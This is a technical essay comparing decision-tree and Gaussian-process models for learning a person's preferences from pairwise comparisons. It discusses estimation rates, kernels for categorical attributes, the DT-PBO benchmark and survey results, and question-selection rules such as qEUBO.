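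David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proved in 1998 that no linear estimator, meaning one that multiplies the scores by a fixed matrix, improves on this rate. *Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (Sadhanala, Wang and Tibshirani, 2016) restates the result for functions whose rises and falls add up to at most a fixed amount, which can include both jumps and gradual slopes. The worst-case mean squared error over this class shrinks as n^(−1/2) for the best linear estimator and as n^(−2/3) for the best estimator of any kind. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 scores at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. The paper explains that linear estimates are either smooth everywhere or wiggly everywhere, so they can't be smooth in one place and steep in another.

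The gap between linear estimators and the best ones is much smaller if the utility bends sharply but does not jump. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) gives rates of n^(−3/4) for linear estimators and n^(−4/5) for the best when the function's slope, rather than its value, has limited total variation. Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes roughly 460 scores with a linear estimator and 320 with the best. A tenant whose utility starts to decline at 1,000 is therefore much less of a problem for a smooth model than one whose utility drops suddenly there. With two attributes, the gap for jumps widens. For scores on a square grid, Sadhanala and colleagues show that if the permitted total variation grows in proportion to the side of the grid, the worst-case error of every linear estimator stops shrinking. The error of the best method still falls roughly as n^(−1/2).

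Gaussian processes fall under this limit because, in regression with a fixed kernel, the posterior mean is a fixed matrix times the scores. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) shows this for kernel ridge regression, which uses the same formula. Agapiou and Wang (2021), in *Laplace priors and spatial inhomogeneity in Bayesian inverse problems*, extend the limit to the whole posterior, proving that no Gaussian prior can beat the linear rate over functions that are smooth in some regions and rough in others. A prior with heavier tails can beat that rate. It builds the function from wavelets, which are short localised waves, and gives their coefficients Laplace distributions, so that most coefficients are small and a few are large.

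A tree with a fixed partition is also a linear estimator, since it averages the scores in predetermined groups. The tree's advantage at a jump in an unexpected place comes from learning the partition, since flat leaves alone would not help. *Adaptive Estimation of Multivariate Piecewise Polynomials and Bounded Variation Functions* (2019) studies a tree fitted by searching all partitions for the best one. If the true function is constant on k rectangles, the tree's error with N scores is proportional to (k/N) log(eN/k), which is nearly 1/N and the best possible rate. This holds for any such function of two attributes, and for more attributes if the rectangles are regular enough. The guarantee does not cover DT-PBO, because DT-PBO chooses its splits greedily.

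The order reverses when the utility is linear. A tree with L equal leaves has a squared error proportional to 1/L² from its steps and to L/n from noise. Choosing L to minimize the total gives an error proportional to n^(−2/3), while fitting a straight line gives 1/n.

None of these results covers comparisons, where each answer concerns a difference and the fitted utilities are not a linear function of the answers. Fitting the lengthscale to the data also breaks linearity, although the same lengthscale must still apply to all rents. The nearest result concerns yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a dose of a drug works. In *Hierarchical Besov-Laplace priors for spatially inhomogeneous binary classification*, Dolmeta and Giordano (2025) prove that a Laplace wavelet prior reaches the best rate even when the smoothness of the true function is unknown. Their theorem covers sharp continuous changes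 but not jumps, and they rely on earlier work in other settings to show the weakness of Gaussian priors. *Increasing domain asymptotics for covariate-based nonparametric Bayesian intensity estimation* (2026) also refers to the simpler regression model for this weakness.

The rates are also a poor guide to results for a person who answers thirty questions. The ratio between n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/3) is n^(1/6), which is only 1.8 at n = 30, and the constants that the theory leaves out could easily matter more. The mechanism should still apply, since a smooth kernel makes a sharp drop improbable whatever form the data take, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

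### Kernels for categories

A category presents a different problem because neighbourhoods, unlike rents, have no numerical distance between them. Coding North, Centre and South as 1, 2 and 3 would create artificial distances, making North more similar to Centre than to South.

The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which replaces the attribute with one yes-or-no attribute per category. Two flats in different neighbourhoods then differ on two of these. With every lengthscale set to 1, a radial basis function kernel gives them a correlation of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the difference in utility has a prior standard deviation of 1.12. That is close to the tree's 1.41, so a smooth kernel can give two categories very different utilities.

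One-hot coding is worse at representing which categories resemble each other. With separate lengthscales, the correlation between two categories is the product of two numbers, one for each category, and neither can exceed 1. Suppose a city has two similar districts in the north and two in the south, and each similar pair should have a correlation of 0.9. All four numbers must then be at least 0.9, so the correlation between any northern district and any southern one is at least 0.81, however different they are.

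An overlap kernel sets the correlation between two options to the share of categorical attributes on which they agree. If the attributes are pet policy, furnishing and neighbourhood, two flats that differ only in neighbourhood have a correlation of 2/3. This share is always a valid covariance, because it describes a utility that adds up one independent contribution per attribute. If neighbourhood is the only attribute, the kernel gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is DT-PBO's kernel with neighbourhoods in place of leaves. CoCaBO, a method for optimising over mixed attributes, combines an overlap kernel with an ordinary one for numerical attributes. According to *DT-PBO*, nobody had yet applied CoCaBO to preferential Bayesian optimisation.

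Latent-variable kernels place each category at a point, usually on a plane, and the correlation between two categories falls with the distance between their points. The positions are learned from the data, so districts that tenants value similarly end up close together. Group kernels divide the categories into groups and give all pairs from the same two groups the same covariance. The most flexible kernels learn a separate correlation for every pair of categories.

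| Kernel | What sets the correlation between two categories | Parameters for 12 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Compound symmetry | One value shared by all pairs | 2 |
| Group, simplest form with 3 groups | One value within each group, one between groups | 5 |
| One-hot | A product of one number per category | 12 |
| Latent-variable, on a plane | The distance between two points | 21 |
| Full matrix, equal variances | A separate value for every pair | 66 |

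*A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression* (Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier, 2025) compared 23 kernels on 42 datasets drawn from ten mathematical and engineering functions, such as the bending of beams with twelve cross-sections, at several sample sizes between 27 and 216. When the categories had known groups, group kernels clearly did best. Without known groups, full-matrix kernels did very well if the fit could run for hours, but group kernels with estimated groups did better at the software's default settings. Latent-variable kernels were reliably among the best. One-hot coding and compound symmetry were quick to fit but predicted worst.

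It's unclear how much of this ranking would hold with thirty comparisons. Carpintero Perez and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering the categories on the mean and standard deviation of their measured outputs. Comparisons provide no such outputs, so a preference model would need a substitute, such as how often flats in each district win. On the beam problem, the method found the true groups once there were nine measurements per cross-section, but not with three or six. In thirty comparisons among twelve districts, each district appears five times on average. With so little data, compound symmetry may have an advantage because it has only two parameters.

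Audet, Diouane and colleagues (2026) also report in *Surrogate-based categorical neighborhoods for mixed-variable blackbox optimization* that kernels with a matrix of correlations have worked well in Bayesian optimisation. There too, the algorithm usually observes numerical values.

### Splitting a tree on categories

A tree splits on a categorical attribute by sending some of its categories to one side and the rest to the other. There are 2^k ways to assign k categories to two sides, but swapping the sides gives the same split and putting every category on one side splits nothing, which leaves 2^(k−1) − 1 splits. That is one split for two categories, three for three, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. DT-PBO enumerates these splits only for attributes with at most three categories, so each attribute contributes at most three of them at a node.

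Computing time does not require such a low limit. For any split, the sum inside the consistency score equals the wins minus the losses of the categories on one side, because a comparison within that side adds one win and one loss, which cancel. The best split therefore separates the categories with more wins than losses from the others, and an algorithm can find it without trying every split. If the tenant's flats in North won five more comparisons than they lost, those in Centre lost two more than they won, and those in South lost three more than they won, the best split separates North from Centre and South.

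A better reason for the limit is that an attribute with many categories can score well by chance. Suppose the tenant doesn't care about neighbourhood and answers thirty questions about random pairs. The best split on an irrelevant attribute still scores about 0.10 on average with two categories, 0.15 with three and 0.30 with ten. In the earlier example, where pets were worth 1 and low rent 1.5, the expected score for pets was 0.33, so an irrelevant attribute with ten categories would often score higher than a real preference. A designer could recode the ten neighbourhoods as ten yes-or-no attributes, which allows only ten splits at a node, but separating five good neighbourhoods from five bad ones would then take five splits in a row.

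### Models between the two

The simplest compromise is a rougher kernel. Matérn 1/2 needed 16 answers to learn half the drop in the table above, against 455 for the radial basis function. It also has a close connection with trees. Suppose that splits fall at random along the rent axis, on average one every 300. The probability that none falls between two rents x and y is exp(−|x − y|/300), and only then do the two flats share a leaf. Averaged over all the random trees, the tree kernel is therefore

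k(x, y) = s² exp(−|x − y|/300)

which is the Matérn 1/2 kernel with a lengthscale of 300. The Mondrian kernel applies this idea to several attributes, and approximates the average with a limited number of random trees.

A single random tree and a Matérn 1/2 Gaussian process thus have the same prior covariances but different prior distributions over utilities. For flats at 990 and 1,010, the tree has a 6% chance of a split between them, and without a split their difference in utility is exactly zero. A difference of at least 1 in either direction has a prior probability of about 3% under the tree and 0.5% under the Gaussian process. Utilities drawn from the tree prior have a few large changes, while those drawn from the Gaussian process have a great many tiny ones. Laplace wavelet priors share the tree's advantage of allowing a few large changes, though among many small ones. Researchers have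 tried Matérn 1/2 on comparisons, including in DT-PBO's tests.

Other methods model jumps explicitly. A treed Gaussian process divides the options with a tree and fits a separate Gaussian process in each leaf, so utility can jump at a split and vary smoothly within a leaf. To predict utility at a point, a jump Gaussian process draws a boundary nearby and uses only the data on the point's side. Both methods were designed for numerical measurements. With thirty comparisons, each region would have few, and a comparison between flats in different regions would have to inform the utility estimates in both.

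An ordinary Gaussian process is enough if the designer already knows where the steps are. *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* (Zhang, John and colleagues, 2026) describes rounding each input to the nearest whole number before applying the kernel, which makes the estimated function piecewise constant. The same approach would work for a price band that a letting agency has published, but not for a tenant's private price ceiling, because the designer doesn't know where it is.

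Zhang and colleagues also tested a Matérn 5/2 Gaussian process against a random forest of 200 trees on two functions with large flat areas and sharp steps. Both methods searched for the minimum using numerical values. The Gaussian process did about as well as the forest, but it kept sampling near the same poor solutions, and sampling evenly spread points eventually did better. The researchers then changed the search rule so that whenever the algorithm proposed a point too close to an earlier one, it next chose the point with the greatest uncertainty. With this change, the Gaussian process beat the forest on both functions. The forest ran at default settings without the change, so the test doesn't show which model is better, but it does show that a smooth model can find the optimum of a stepped function if the search rule compensates for the model's errors.

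Bayesian trees put a prior on the partition as well as the leaves, and average over many plausible trees. This addresses a weakness of DT-PBO and most other fitted models, which treat their structure as certain. *Bayesian Dyadic Trees and Histograms for Regression* (2017) proves that this kind of method adapts to a step function whose steps are unknown. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees, which suits a tenant with six separate preferences, because six trees with one split each can replace one tree with 64 leaves. *Posterior Concentration for Bayesian Regression Trees and Forests* (2017) shows that single Bayesian trees and BART come close to the best possible rate on smooth functions, and that BART also does so on sums of such functions.

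A related method, BARK, builds a kernel from the trees. The correlation between two options is the share of trees in which they fall in the same leaf, so two flats that share a leaf in six out of ten trees have a correlation of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues consider BART and BARK promising but note that few researchers have tested them even in ordinary optimisation. *DT-PBO* states that existing Bayesian trees do not apply to comparisons. The obstacle seems to be practical, because the probit likelihood works for any tree that assigns utilities. Readability is a harder problem, since a person can't inspect an average over hundreds of trees as they would a single tree.

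Monotone neural networks replace smoothness with the assumption that more of a good attribute never makes an option worse. A monotone utility can be constant up to a rent of 1,000, fall steeply there and stay constant afterwards, without the model having to allow rapid changes everywhere. It also avoids the Gaussian process's earlier mistake of rating a flat with a rent of 300 below one with a rent of 900.

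The neural network ensemble in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) was built for comparisons, unlike most of the hybrids. It consists of eight small networks trained on the same answers from different starting points, and their disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. Passing each weight through an exponential function keeps it positive, which makes the network monotone. On six test problems with simulated decision-makers, the ensemble found better designs than a Gaussian process utility model. It also did so in tests without the monotonicity constraint, so the constraint explains only part of the advantage.

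The approximation theorem that Wang and colleagues cite covers continuous functions with bounded slopes, which can include a very steep fall but not a true jump. The person's preferences must also be monotonic. This is a safe assumption for rent, but not for room temperature, where people dislike both extremes, and it has no meaning for neighbourhoods until someone puts them in order.

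## Direct tests of trees against Gaussian processes

In theory, a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel loses accuracy where the utility drops sharply, and a tree where it slopes, but this does not show which loss matters more after a few dozen or a few hundred answers. The most direct evidence comes from *DT-PBO*, which tests its tree against two Gaussian processes, first on simulated people and then on records of real choices. In the simulations, the tree found better options than the Gaussian processes for some utilities and worse ones for others. On the real choices, neither kind of model was clearly more accurate.

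### Eight artificial utilities

Leenders and colleagues took eight standard test functions from numerical optimisation and used each as the utility of a simulated person. Four have two attributes, three have five and one has six. The simulated person always chooses the option with the higher utility, so the answers contain no noise. Each search began with 20 comparisons spread across the range of options. The algorithm then asked 200 more questions, refitting its model after every answer. At each stage it recommended the option with the highest estimated utility among those already compared, and the researchers recorded the regret. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different starting comparisons.

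Both Gaussian processes compared with the tree had a radial basis function kernel with a separate lengthscale for each attribute. The first, from the widely used software library BoTorch, relies on the Laplace approximation. Like the tree, it used qEUBO to select questions, a rule that looks for pairs whose better member is likely to have a high utility. The second was a skew Gaussian process, which keeps the skew of the exact posterior. It used a different rule to select questions because its software was incompatible with the software for qEUBO. Only the comparison with the BoTorch model therefore holds the question rule fixed.

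| Utility | Attributes | Mean ruggedness | 95th percentile | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong no. 5 | 2 | 1,162 | 8,611 | Tree |
| Hölder | 2 | 703 | 2,356 | Tree |
| Michalewicz | 5 | 489 | 1,842 | About level |
| Levy | 2 | 259 | 913 | About level |
| Schwefel | 5 | 231 | 496 | Tree |
| Branin | 2 | 24 | 84 | About level |
| Rosenbrock | 5 | 11 | 32 | Gaussian processes |
| Hartmann | 6 | 8 | 30 | Gaussian processes |

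Ruggedness here means average curvature. The researchers rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and standardised the utility. At random points x and in random directions d, they then measured

|u(x + hd) − 2u(x) + u(x − hd)| / h²

for several step sizes h. A straight slope scores zero, and a utility that keeps turning from rise to fall scores highly.

The tree won on the two most rugged utilities and lost on the two least rugged, as its advocates would expect. Among the utilities in between, it won on Schwefel but only drew on Levy and Michalewicz, which are more rugged, so something besides ruggedness must affect the outcome.

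The pattern looked neater in the first version of the paper, which judged "spikiness" from plots of the surfaces. It ranked Schwefel above both Levy and Michalewicz, so the tree's three wins were on the three spikiest functions. When the researchers later measured ruggedness, Schwefel fell to fifth. The first version also reported that the skew Gaussian process reached the best option sooner than the tree on Branin and Levy, but the latest version shows no clear winner on either.

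### Rugged is not the same as discontinuous

All eight functions are continuous and have no categorical attributes, so the experiments do not test how the model handles true jumps or categories. The first version of the paper nevertheless presented the experiments as a test of a model that "captures discontinuities and categorical effects".

The ruggedness measure does not detect jumps either. If a person's standardised utility is +1 below a single cut-off in the middle of one attribute and −1 above it, the formula gives 2/h² for points within one step, h, of the cut-off and zero for all others, which averages to 4/h. With a step of 0.1, the mean ruggedness is 40, not far above Branin's. With a step of 0.01, it is 400, between Levy's and Michalewicz's, but the 95th percentile is zero because only 2% of points lie within 0.01 of the cut-off. For a smooth utility, the mean would converge as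 the step shrank.

The De Jong function comes closest to a jump. With its sign reversed, so that higher is better, it is flat at about −500 except for 25 narrow peaks, whose tops lie between −24 and −1. On the way to the highest peak, utility climbs from −446 to −12 over about 2% of the attribute's range. A tenant's threshold would be equally abrupt if their utility dropped as rent rose from 990 to 1,010 in a market where rents ran from 500 to 1,500. No one could tell such a slope from a jump with thirty answers, so the function's continuity is a smaller objection than it first appears.

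A bigger objection is that the towers look nothing like a tenant's cut-offs. They cover about 4% of the options, so most of the search is spent finding them. Their shape also favours a tree. Because the formula uses sixth powers of the distance along each attribute, each tower is nearly square with its sides parallel to the axes, so a tree can isolate one with four splits.

The tenant who wants a low rent and a landlord who allows pets is much easier to satisfy. If a quarter of flats meet both conditions, five flats picked at random include a perfect one 76% of the time. Either model would soon reach zero regret, so a search experiment would show no difference between them. Learning where the cut-off lies and predicting choices near it is harder, but regret does not measure that.

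### Rougher kernels

The tree outperformed both Gaussian processes on De Jong, Hölder and Schwefel whichever kernel they used. Leenders and colleagues repeated the experiments with the Matérn 5/2, 3/2 and 1/2 kernels in both Gaussian processes because the radial basis function kernel might be too smooth for rugged utilities. No kernel was best on every function. The Laplace approximation cannot explain the losses either, because the skew Gaussian process, which does not use it, also lost.

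The result for Matérn 1/2 is the most informative. With one attribute, this kernel has the same prior covariances as an average over random trees, yet it did not match a tree that learns its own splits. There is similar evidence from numerical data. According to *BARK* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian tree kernel for optimisation, Linero showed in 2017 that a sum of Bayesian trees approaches a Gaussian process with a similar kernel as the number of trees grows. Linero also remarked that the trees predict better in practice than that Gaussian process. Learning where the changes are seems to work better than allowing for roughness everywhere.

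None of the four kernels that *DT-PBO* checks is additive. An additive kernel is an important alternative because Schwefel and Michalewicz are both sums of functions of one attribute each. A Gaussian process with an additive kernel would learn one curve per attribute, which should take far fewer answers than learning a general function of five attributes. A person could also read the five curves, and *DT-PBO* itself exempts additive kernels from its description of Gaussian processes as black boxes.

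### Noise, depth and the number of attributes

Real people waver, so the researchers also ran the searches with noisy answers. They scaled the noise to each function, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (r × M))

where M is the median difference in utility between two random options. At r = 1, the simulated person gets a typical pair right 84% of the time. With noise, the tree did at least as well as the Gaussian processes on every function except Hartmann. The advantage of the Gaussian processes on Rosenbrock thus depended on error-free answers. This is some of the better evidence for the tree, because noisy answers are what it would meet in practice.

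The tree also needed little tuning. Its one numerical setting, the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, had little effect on the final regret except at extreme values. Trees limited to a depth of four to six did as well as deeper ones on seven of the eight functions, and extra depth helped only slightly on the eighth, Michalewicz. Leenders and colleagues regard trees of this depth as readable. A patient reader could follow a full tree of depth four, which has 16 leaves, but a full tree of depth six has 64 and would be harder to follow.

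The researchers varied the number of attributes for four of the functions, up to 15. The tree fell behind the Gaussian processes on Rosenbrock and Levy when there were more than about seven or eight attributes. They suggest that a smooth kernel can fit these functions from relatively few answers, whereas the tree doesn't assume smoothness and needs more data. They describe all the models as performing similarly on Schwefel and Michalewicz, whatever the number of attributes. This fits poorly with the tree's clear win on Schwefel in the main experiment, and suggests that the win may not extend far beyond five attributes.

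They defend the tree by arguing that people find it hard to compare options with many attributes, so decision support usually keeps the number low. But options have ten attributes in one of the two surveys they used to test the model, and up to twenty in the other.

### Running time

The tree was much faster. The table gives the average total time in seconds for 200 questions on two of the functions, in both versions of the paper.

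| | Levy, first version | Levy, latest | Michalewicz, first version | Michalewicz, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | about 30 | 14 | about 30 | 11 |
| Gaussian process | about 1,000 | 274 | about 1,700 | 395 |
| Skew Gaussian process | about 1,350 | 1,346 | almost 2,900 | 2,870 |

Across all eight functions, the latest times are 11 to 17 seconds for the tree, 96 to 436 seconds for the ordinary Gaussian process and 1,091 to 4,371 seconds for the skew Gaussian process. The ordinary Gaussian process is about four times faster than in the first version, so the tree's speed advantage over it on these two functions is now 19 to 35 times, down from 33 to 57 times.

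The tree is faster mostly because its matrix is smaller and it has no lengthscales to refit after each answer. The skew Gaussian process was the slowest even though it refitted its lengthscales only after every tenth answer.

The wait between questions is what matters to a person at a screen. The tree takes less than a tenth of a second per question, the ordinary Gaussian process between half a second and just over two seconds, and the skew Gaussian process between 5 and 22 seconds. Participants in the study by Zintgraf and colleagues took about four seconds to answer each question. A two-second delay would be tolerable, and thirty questions would take less time than these averages imply, because the matrices are smaller when there are fewer answers. The tree's speed is therefore a decisive advantage over the skew Gaussian process but a minor one over the ordinary one, at least when only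 one person is waiting.

### The search rule and the model

Regret after 200 questions depends on both the algorithm's model of utility and the questions it asked. Two features of the search may have favoured the tree.

*Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the first rival, which combined BoTorch's Gaussian process with this type of question rule. When attributes are continuous, the rule almost always proposes two options that the person has never seen, so each answer links two new options only to each other. After 20 starting comparisons and 200 questions, there could be 440 options in 220 separate pairs. The answers alone don't show how one pair compares with another, so the model has to rely on its kernel to relate them, and its calculations can become numerically unstable. The first version of *DT-PBO* reports unstable matrix inversions of this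 kind on Branin and De Jong.

A tree is less affected because it groups options into leaves. If two questions each compare a new cheap flat with a new expensive one, both answers help estimate the same difference between two leaves. Shao and colleagues offer a correction for the Gaussian process that pulls uncertain utilities more strongly towards zero during fitting. Applying the correction only when the model's uncertainty about recent answers was low improved results by up to 10.9% across 11 benchmarks with 5 to 20 attributes. A gain of that size might change which method wins a close comparison, but nothing indicates that it would reverse the result on De Jong.

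The other feature is randomness. A tree can be used to choose which leaves to compare, but it doesn't distinguish between options within a leaf. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), which uses the DT-PBO tree to search for designs with several objectives, draws options at random from the chosen leaves. On a rugged utility, random draws can find a peak that a smooth model would have ruled out. Wider sampling also helped the Gaussian process that Zhang and colleagues tested on stepped functions. The tree's wins may therefore come partly from wider exploration as well as from a better model of the utility.

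The same paper gives a small example of what the tree can learn quickly. A decision-maker compares three designs with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the first objective, prefers 0.4 to both others, and prefers 0.2 to 0.8. A split at 0.3 gets a consistency score of zero, because one answer favours each side. A split at 0.6 gets 2/3, so the tree makes that split first and then separates 0.2 from 0.4. After three answers, the tree ranks the range from 0.3 to 0.6 highest.

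### Ten kinds of sushi

The sushi data are people's rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi, converted into pairs. In the latest version of *DT-PBO*, the tree correctly predicted 88.8% of held-out comparisons and the Gaussian process 89.5%, which is not a meaningful difference. Both figures are high partly because some held-out answers can be inferred from the training data without any knowledge of the attributes. For example, if the training data show that a person prefers tuna to squid and squid to egg, that person must also prefer tuna to egg. The test involves no unfamiliar sushi, so it is weak evidence of how well either model would value an option that nobody has compared.

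For the search experiment, Leenders and colleagues measured regret based on the top three. The sushi truly ranked first, second and third have values of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the values of the other seven rise from 1/7 for fourth place to 1 for tenth. The regret is the total value of the sushi that the model wrongly leaves out of the top three or wrongly puts in. Replacing the third with the fourth gives a regret of 1/3 + 1/7, or about 0.48, and replacing the favourite with the least liked gives 2. The order within the top three does not matter, so a tree that puts exactly those three in its best leaf has zero regret. A tree that has not yet split puts all ten in joint first place, so it wrongly includes seven sushi and has a regret of 4.

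In the first version of the paper, the tree's regret was slightly lower than that of the Gaussian process, and the tree recovered the full ranking much better. The researchers called this comparison slightly unfair, because they had changed the rule for choosing the tree's questions. The standard rule undervalues pairs from the same leaf, since the model predicts no difference in utility between two items in a leaf. But only comparisons between a leaf's own members can split it, so without them a favourite may stay grouped with mediocre sushi. The researchers therefore gave priority to pairs within a leaf, and in the latest version to pairs within the best leaf.

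The tree did much better with this change than with the standard rule. Its good result on sushi therefore depends on an addition that the Gaussian process did not have or need. The experiments with artificial utilities did not include this addition, so they may understate what the tree can do.

### Two surveys with few test questions

Two surveys provide a harder test, because respondents chose between new combinations of attributes in each question. The first is the survey from Belarus about breast-cancer screening, in which each task described two screening programmes by ten attributes. Leenders and colleagues excluded six of the 434 respondents for declining both options in more than 80% of their tasks. In the second survey, Americans chose between imaginary presidential candidates described by four to twenty attributes. The researchers fitted a separate model to each respondent and held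 back a few of that person's answers for testing.

| | Breast-cancer screening | Presidential candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 428 | not stated |
| Training and test comparisons per person | 16 and 2 | 27 and 3 |
| Tree, training accuracy | 99% | 93% |
| Gaussian process, training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Tree, test accuracy (standard deviation) | 55% (33) | 68% (27) |
| Gaussian process, test accuracy (standard deviation) | 55% (40) | 62% (29) |

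Both models fitted the training answers almost perfectly and predicted new ones poorly. In the screening survey, they barely beat a coin toss.

The standard deviations are large mostly because the test sets are tiny. With two test comparisons, a person's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and random guessing would give a standard deviation of 35 points. The averages over 428 people are far more precise, with a standard error of less than two points, so both models do predict screening choices better than chance, though not by much.

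The paper gives two test accuracies for the tree on the screening survey, 63% in its main results and 55% in its appendix. Averages over 428 people are precise enough that two random selections of test questions would rarely produce a gap of eight points. The Gaussian process's accuracy is 55%, so the tree may have a useful lead if the main results are right, but it has none if the appendix is right.

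The tree leads by six points on the presidential candidates. Whether this is more than chance depends on the number of respondents, which is not stated. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the gap would be twice its standard error with about 175 respondents and equal to its standard error with about 45.

The scoring may also put the tree at a disadvantage. A shallow tree often puts both options in the same leaf and so predicts an exact tie, which a Gaussian process almost never does. The researchers cite these ties to explain why the tree did not reach 100% on the training data, so a tie evidently does not count as a correct prediction. If the tree tied on 10% of the test pairs and those counted as errors, an overall accuracy of 55% would mean 61% on the other pairs.

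Neither survey compares the tree and the Gaussian process with an additive model. In the smartphone and computer studies, additive models predicted about as well as models built on cut-offs. With 16 answers and ten attributes, a simple additive model might predict better than both the tree and the Gaussian process.

### Rivals that the tests left out

The surveys consist mostly of categorical attributes, where advocates of trees expect the greatest advantage. But *DT-PBO* did not include a Gaussian process with a kernel designed for categories. Its tree also has a limit of three options for splitting on a categorical attribute, and half of the twenty attributes in the presidential survey, including race, religion and profession, have four verbal options. To split on these from the start, the tree would need them recoded as yes-or-no attributes.

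Results in *Global and Preference-based Optimization with Mixed Variables using Piecewise Affine Surrogates* (Zhu and Bemporad, 2023) suggest that the choice of kernel can matter more than the choice between trees and Gaussian processes. The paper's model clusters the options into regions with straight boundaries and fits a separate sloping plane in each, so its utility can jump as a tree's can, although the model is not a tree. The planes must give every winner a better value than the loser by a fixed margin, and where the answers make this impossible, the algorithm minimises the total shortfall. For ties, the two values must lie within the margin of each other.

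Zhu and Bemporad tested the model on artificial problems with two, three and five categorical attributes. It learned only from comparisons, while the other methods were given the numerical value of each option they tried. The table shows the best value each method found after trying 100 options, averaged over 20 runs. Higher values are better, and the column headings give the highest possible value.

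| Method | Learned from | Two categorical attributes (0.206) | Three (0.722) | Five (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise planes | comparisons | 0.181 | 0.454 | −1.89 |
| Gaussian process, categorical kernel (better of two versions) | values | 0.135 | 0.537 | −2.51 |
| Gaussian process, one-hot coding | values | 0.010 | 0.008 | −3.08 |
| Random forest | values | 0.064 | 0.108 | −3.01 |

The Gaussian process with one-hot coding did very badly, although it had more information than the piecewise model. With CoCaBO's categorical kernel, it was competitive, and after 200 options it had overtaken the piecewise model on the first two problems but not on the third. The random forest stayed well behind this Gaussian process on the first two problems. On the third, it was behind after 100 options but ahead after 200.

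These figures are not a controlled comparison of models, because the methods also differed in how they chose which options to try. Zhu and Bemporad also read most of the competing methods' results off a graph in an earlier paper. On two realistic problems that involved tuning image classifiers, all the methods finished within about two percentage points of each other. Still, the gap between the two Gaussian processes is large enough to show that beating a Gaussian process that uses an ordinary kernel does not establish that trees handle categories better.

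Models that combine trees and Gaussian processes are missing too. *Tree ensemble kernels for Bayesian optimization with known constraints over mixed-feature spaces* (2022) uses a collection of trees as the kernel of a Gaussian process, and *BARK* does the same with Bayesian trees. Both were built to learn from numerical values, but either could in principle learn from pairwise comparisons. Testing one against a single readable tree would then show how much less accurate the single tree is.

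No independent team appears to have repeated the DT-PBO experiments. A comparison with a categorical kernel would now be easier to run, because *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process with a kernel for mixed attributes to pairwise comparisons. The options are health profiles of people with Parkinson's disease, each with 13 scores for problems such as tremor, hallucinations and poor sleep. Giordani and colleagues use the model to compare ways of choosing questions for clinicians, and do not test it against a tree.

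## Uncertainty and the choice of the next question

When a model chooses its own questions, its uncertainty determines what data it collects. A model fitted to a fixed dataset may understate its uncertainty and still recommend the right flat, but the mistake is harder to correct when the model also chooses the questions. If three early answers make it nearly certain that the tenant dislikes ground-floor flats, it will stop offering them and never collect the answers that would show the first three were a fluke. Overstating the uncertainty wastes questions on comparisons whose outcome the model could have predicted.

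### The expected utility of the better option

An acquisition function scores every comparison that the algorithm could ask for next. DT-PBO uses qEUBO, the expected utility of the best option. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, introduced it for pairs, and Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended it to larger sets. For two options,

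qEUBO(x, y) = E[max(u(x), u(y))]

where the expectation is over the posterior. If the posterior is normal, this becomes

qEUBO(x, y) = μ(y) + d Φ(d/s) + s φ(d/s)

where d is the difference between the estimated utilities, μ(x) − μ(y), and s is the posterior standard deviation of u(x) − u(y).

| Pair of flats | Estimated utilities | s | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
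| Uncertain | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| Uncertain and unpromising | 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The algorithm asks about the second pair. The weaker flat in that pair has a lower estimate than either flat in the safe pair, but could be much better than both. The third pair is just as uncertain, but neither of its flats is likely to be the best.

The formula leaves out how much the model would learn from the answer, but Lin and colleagues prove that when answers contain no errors, a pair that maximises qEUBO also maximises the expected utility of the flat that the algorithm recommends after the answer. This expected utility is the question's value. It is at least the pair's qEUBO, because the algorithm could always recommend the winner. For any question, the two flats that the algorithm would recommend after the two possible answers form a pair whose qEUBO is at least that question's value.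 No question can therefore have a higher value than the one with the highest qEUBO.

With noisy answers and the probit likelihood, the chosen question falls short of the best question with error-free answers by at most 0.30σ. This bound applies only one question ahead, and a series of individually optimal questions need not be the best series. Even so, in tests by Astudillo and colleagues with simulated, noisy decision-makers, qEUBO led to lower regret than its rivals on five of six problems.

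### Expected improvement and Thompson sampling

Expected improvement scores a pair by how far its better member is likely to exceed the highest current estimate, counting any shortfall as zero. This works well when the algorithm can measure utility directly, because measuring the current favourite again can't reveal a better option. But when the algorithm learns from comparisons, the main way to find out whether a new option is better than the favourite is to compare the two.

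Suppose the model gives flat A a utility of 1 with no uncertainty. Its utility estimates for two new flats are independent, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Question | Expected improvement | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|
| A against a new flat | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| One new flat against the other | 0.36 | 1.06 |

Expected improvement favours comparing the new flats with each other, which leaves open whether either is better than A. Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can go on indefinitely by constructing a case in which regret under expected improvement never falls below a fixed positive amount, however many questions the person answers.

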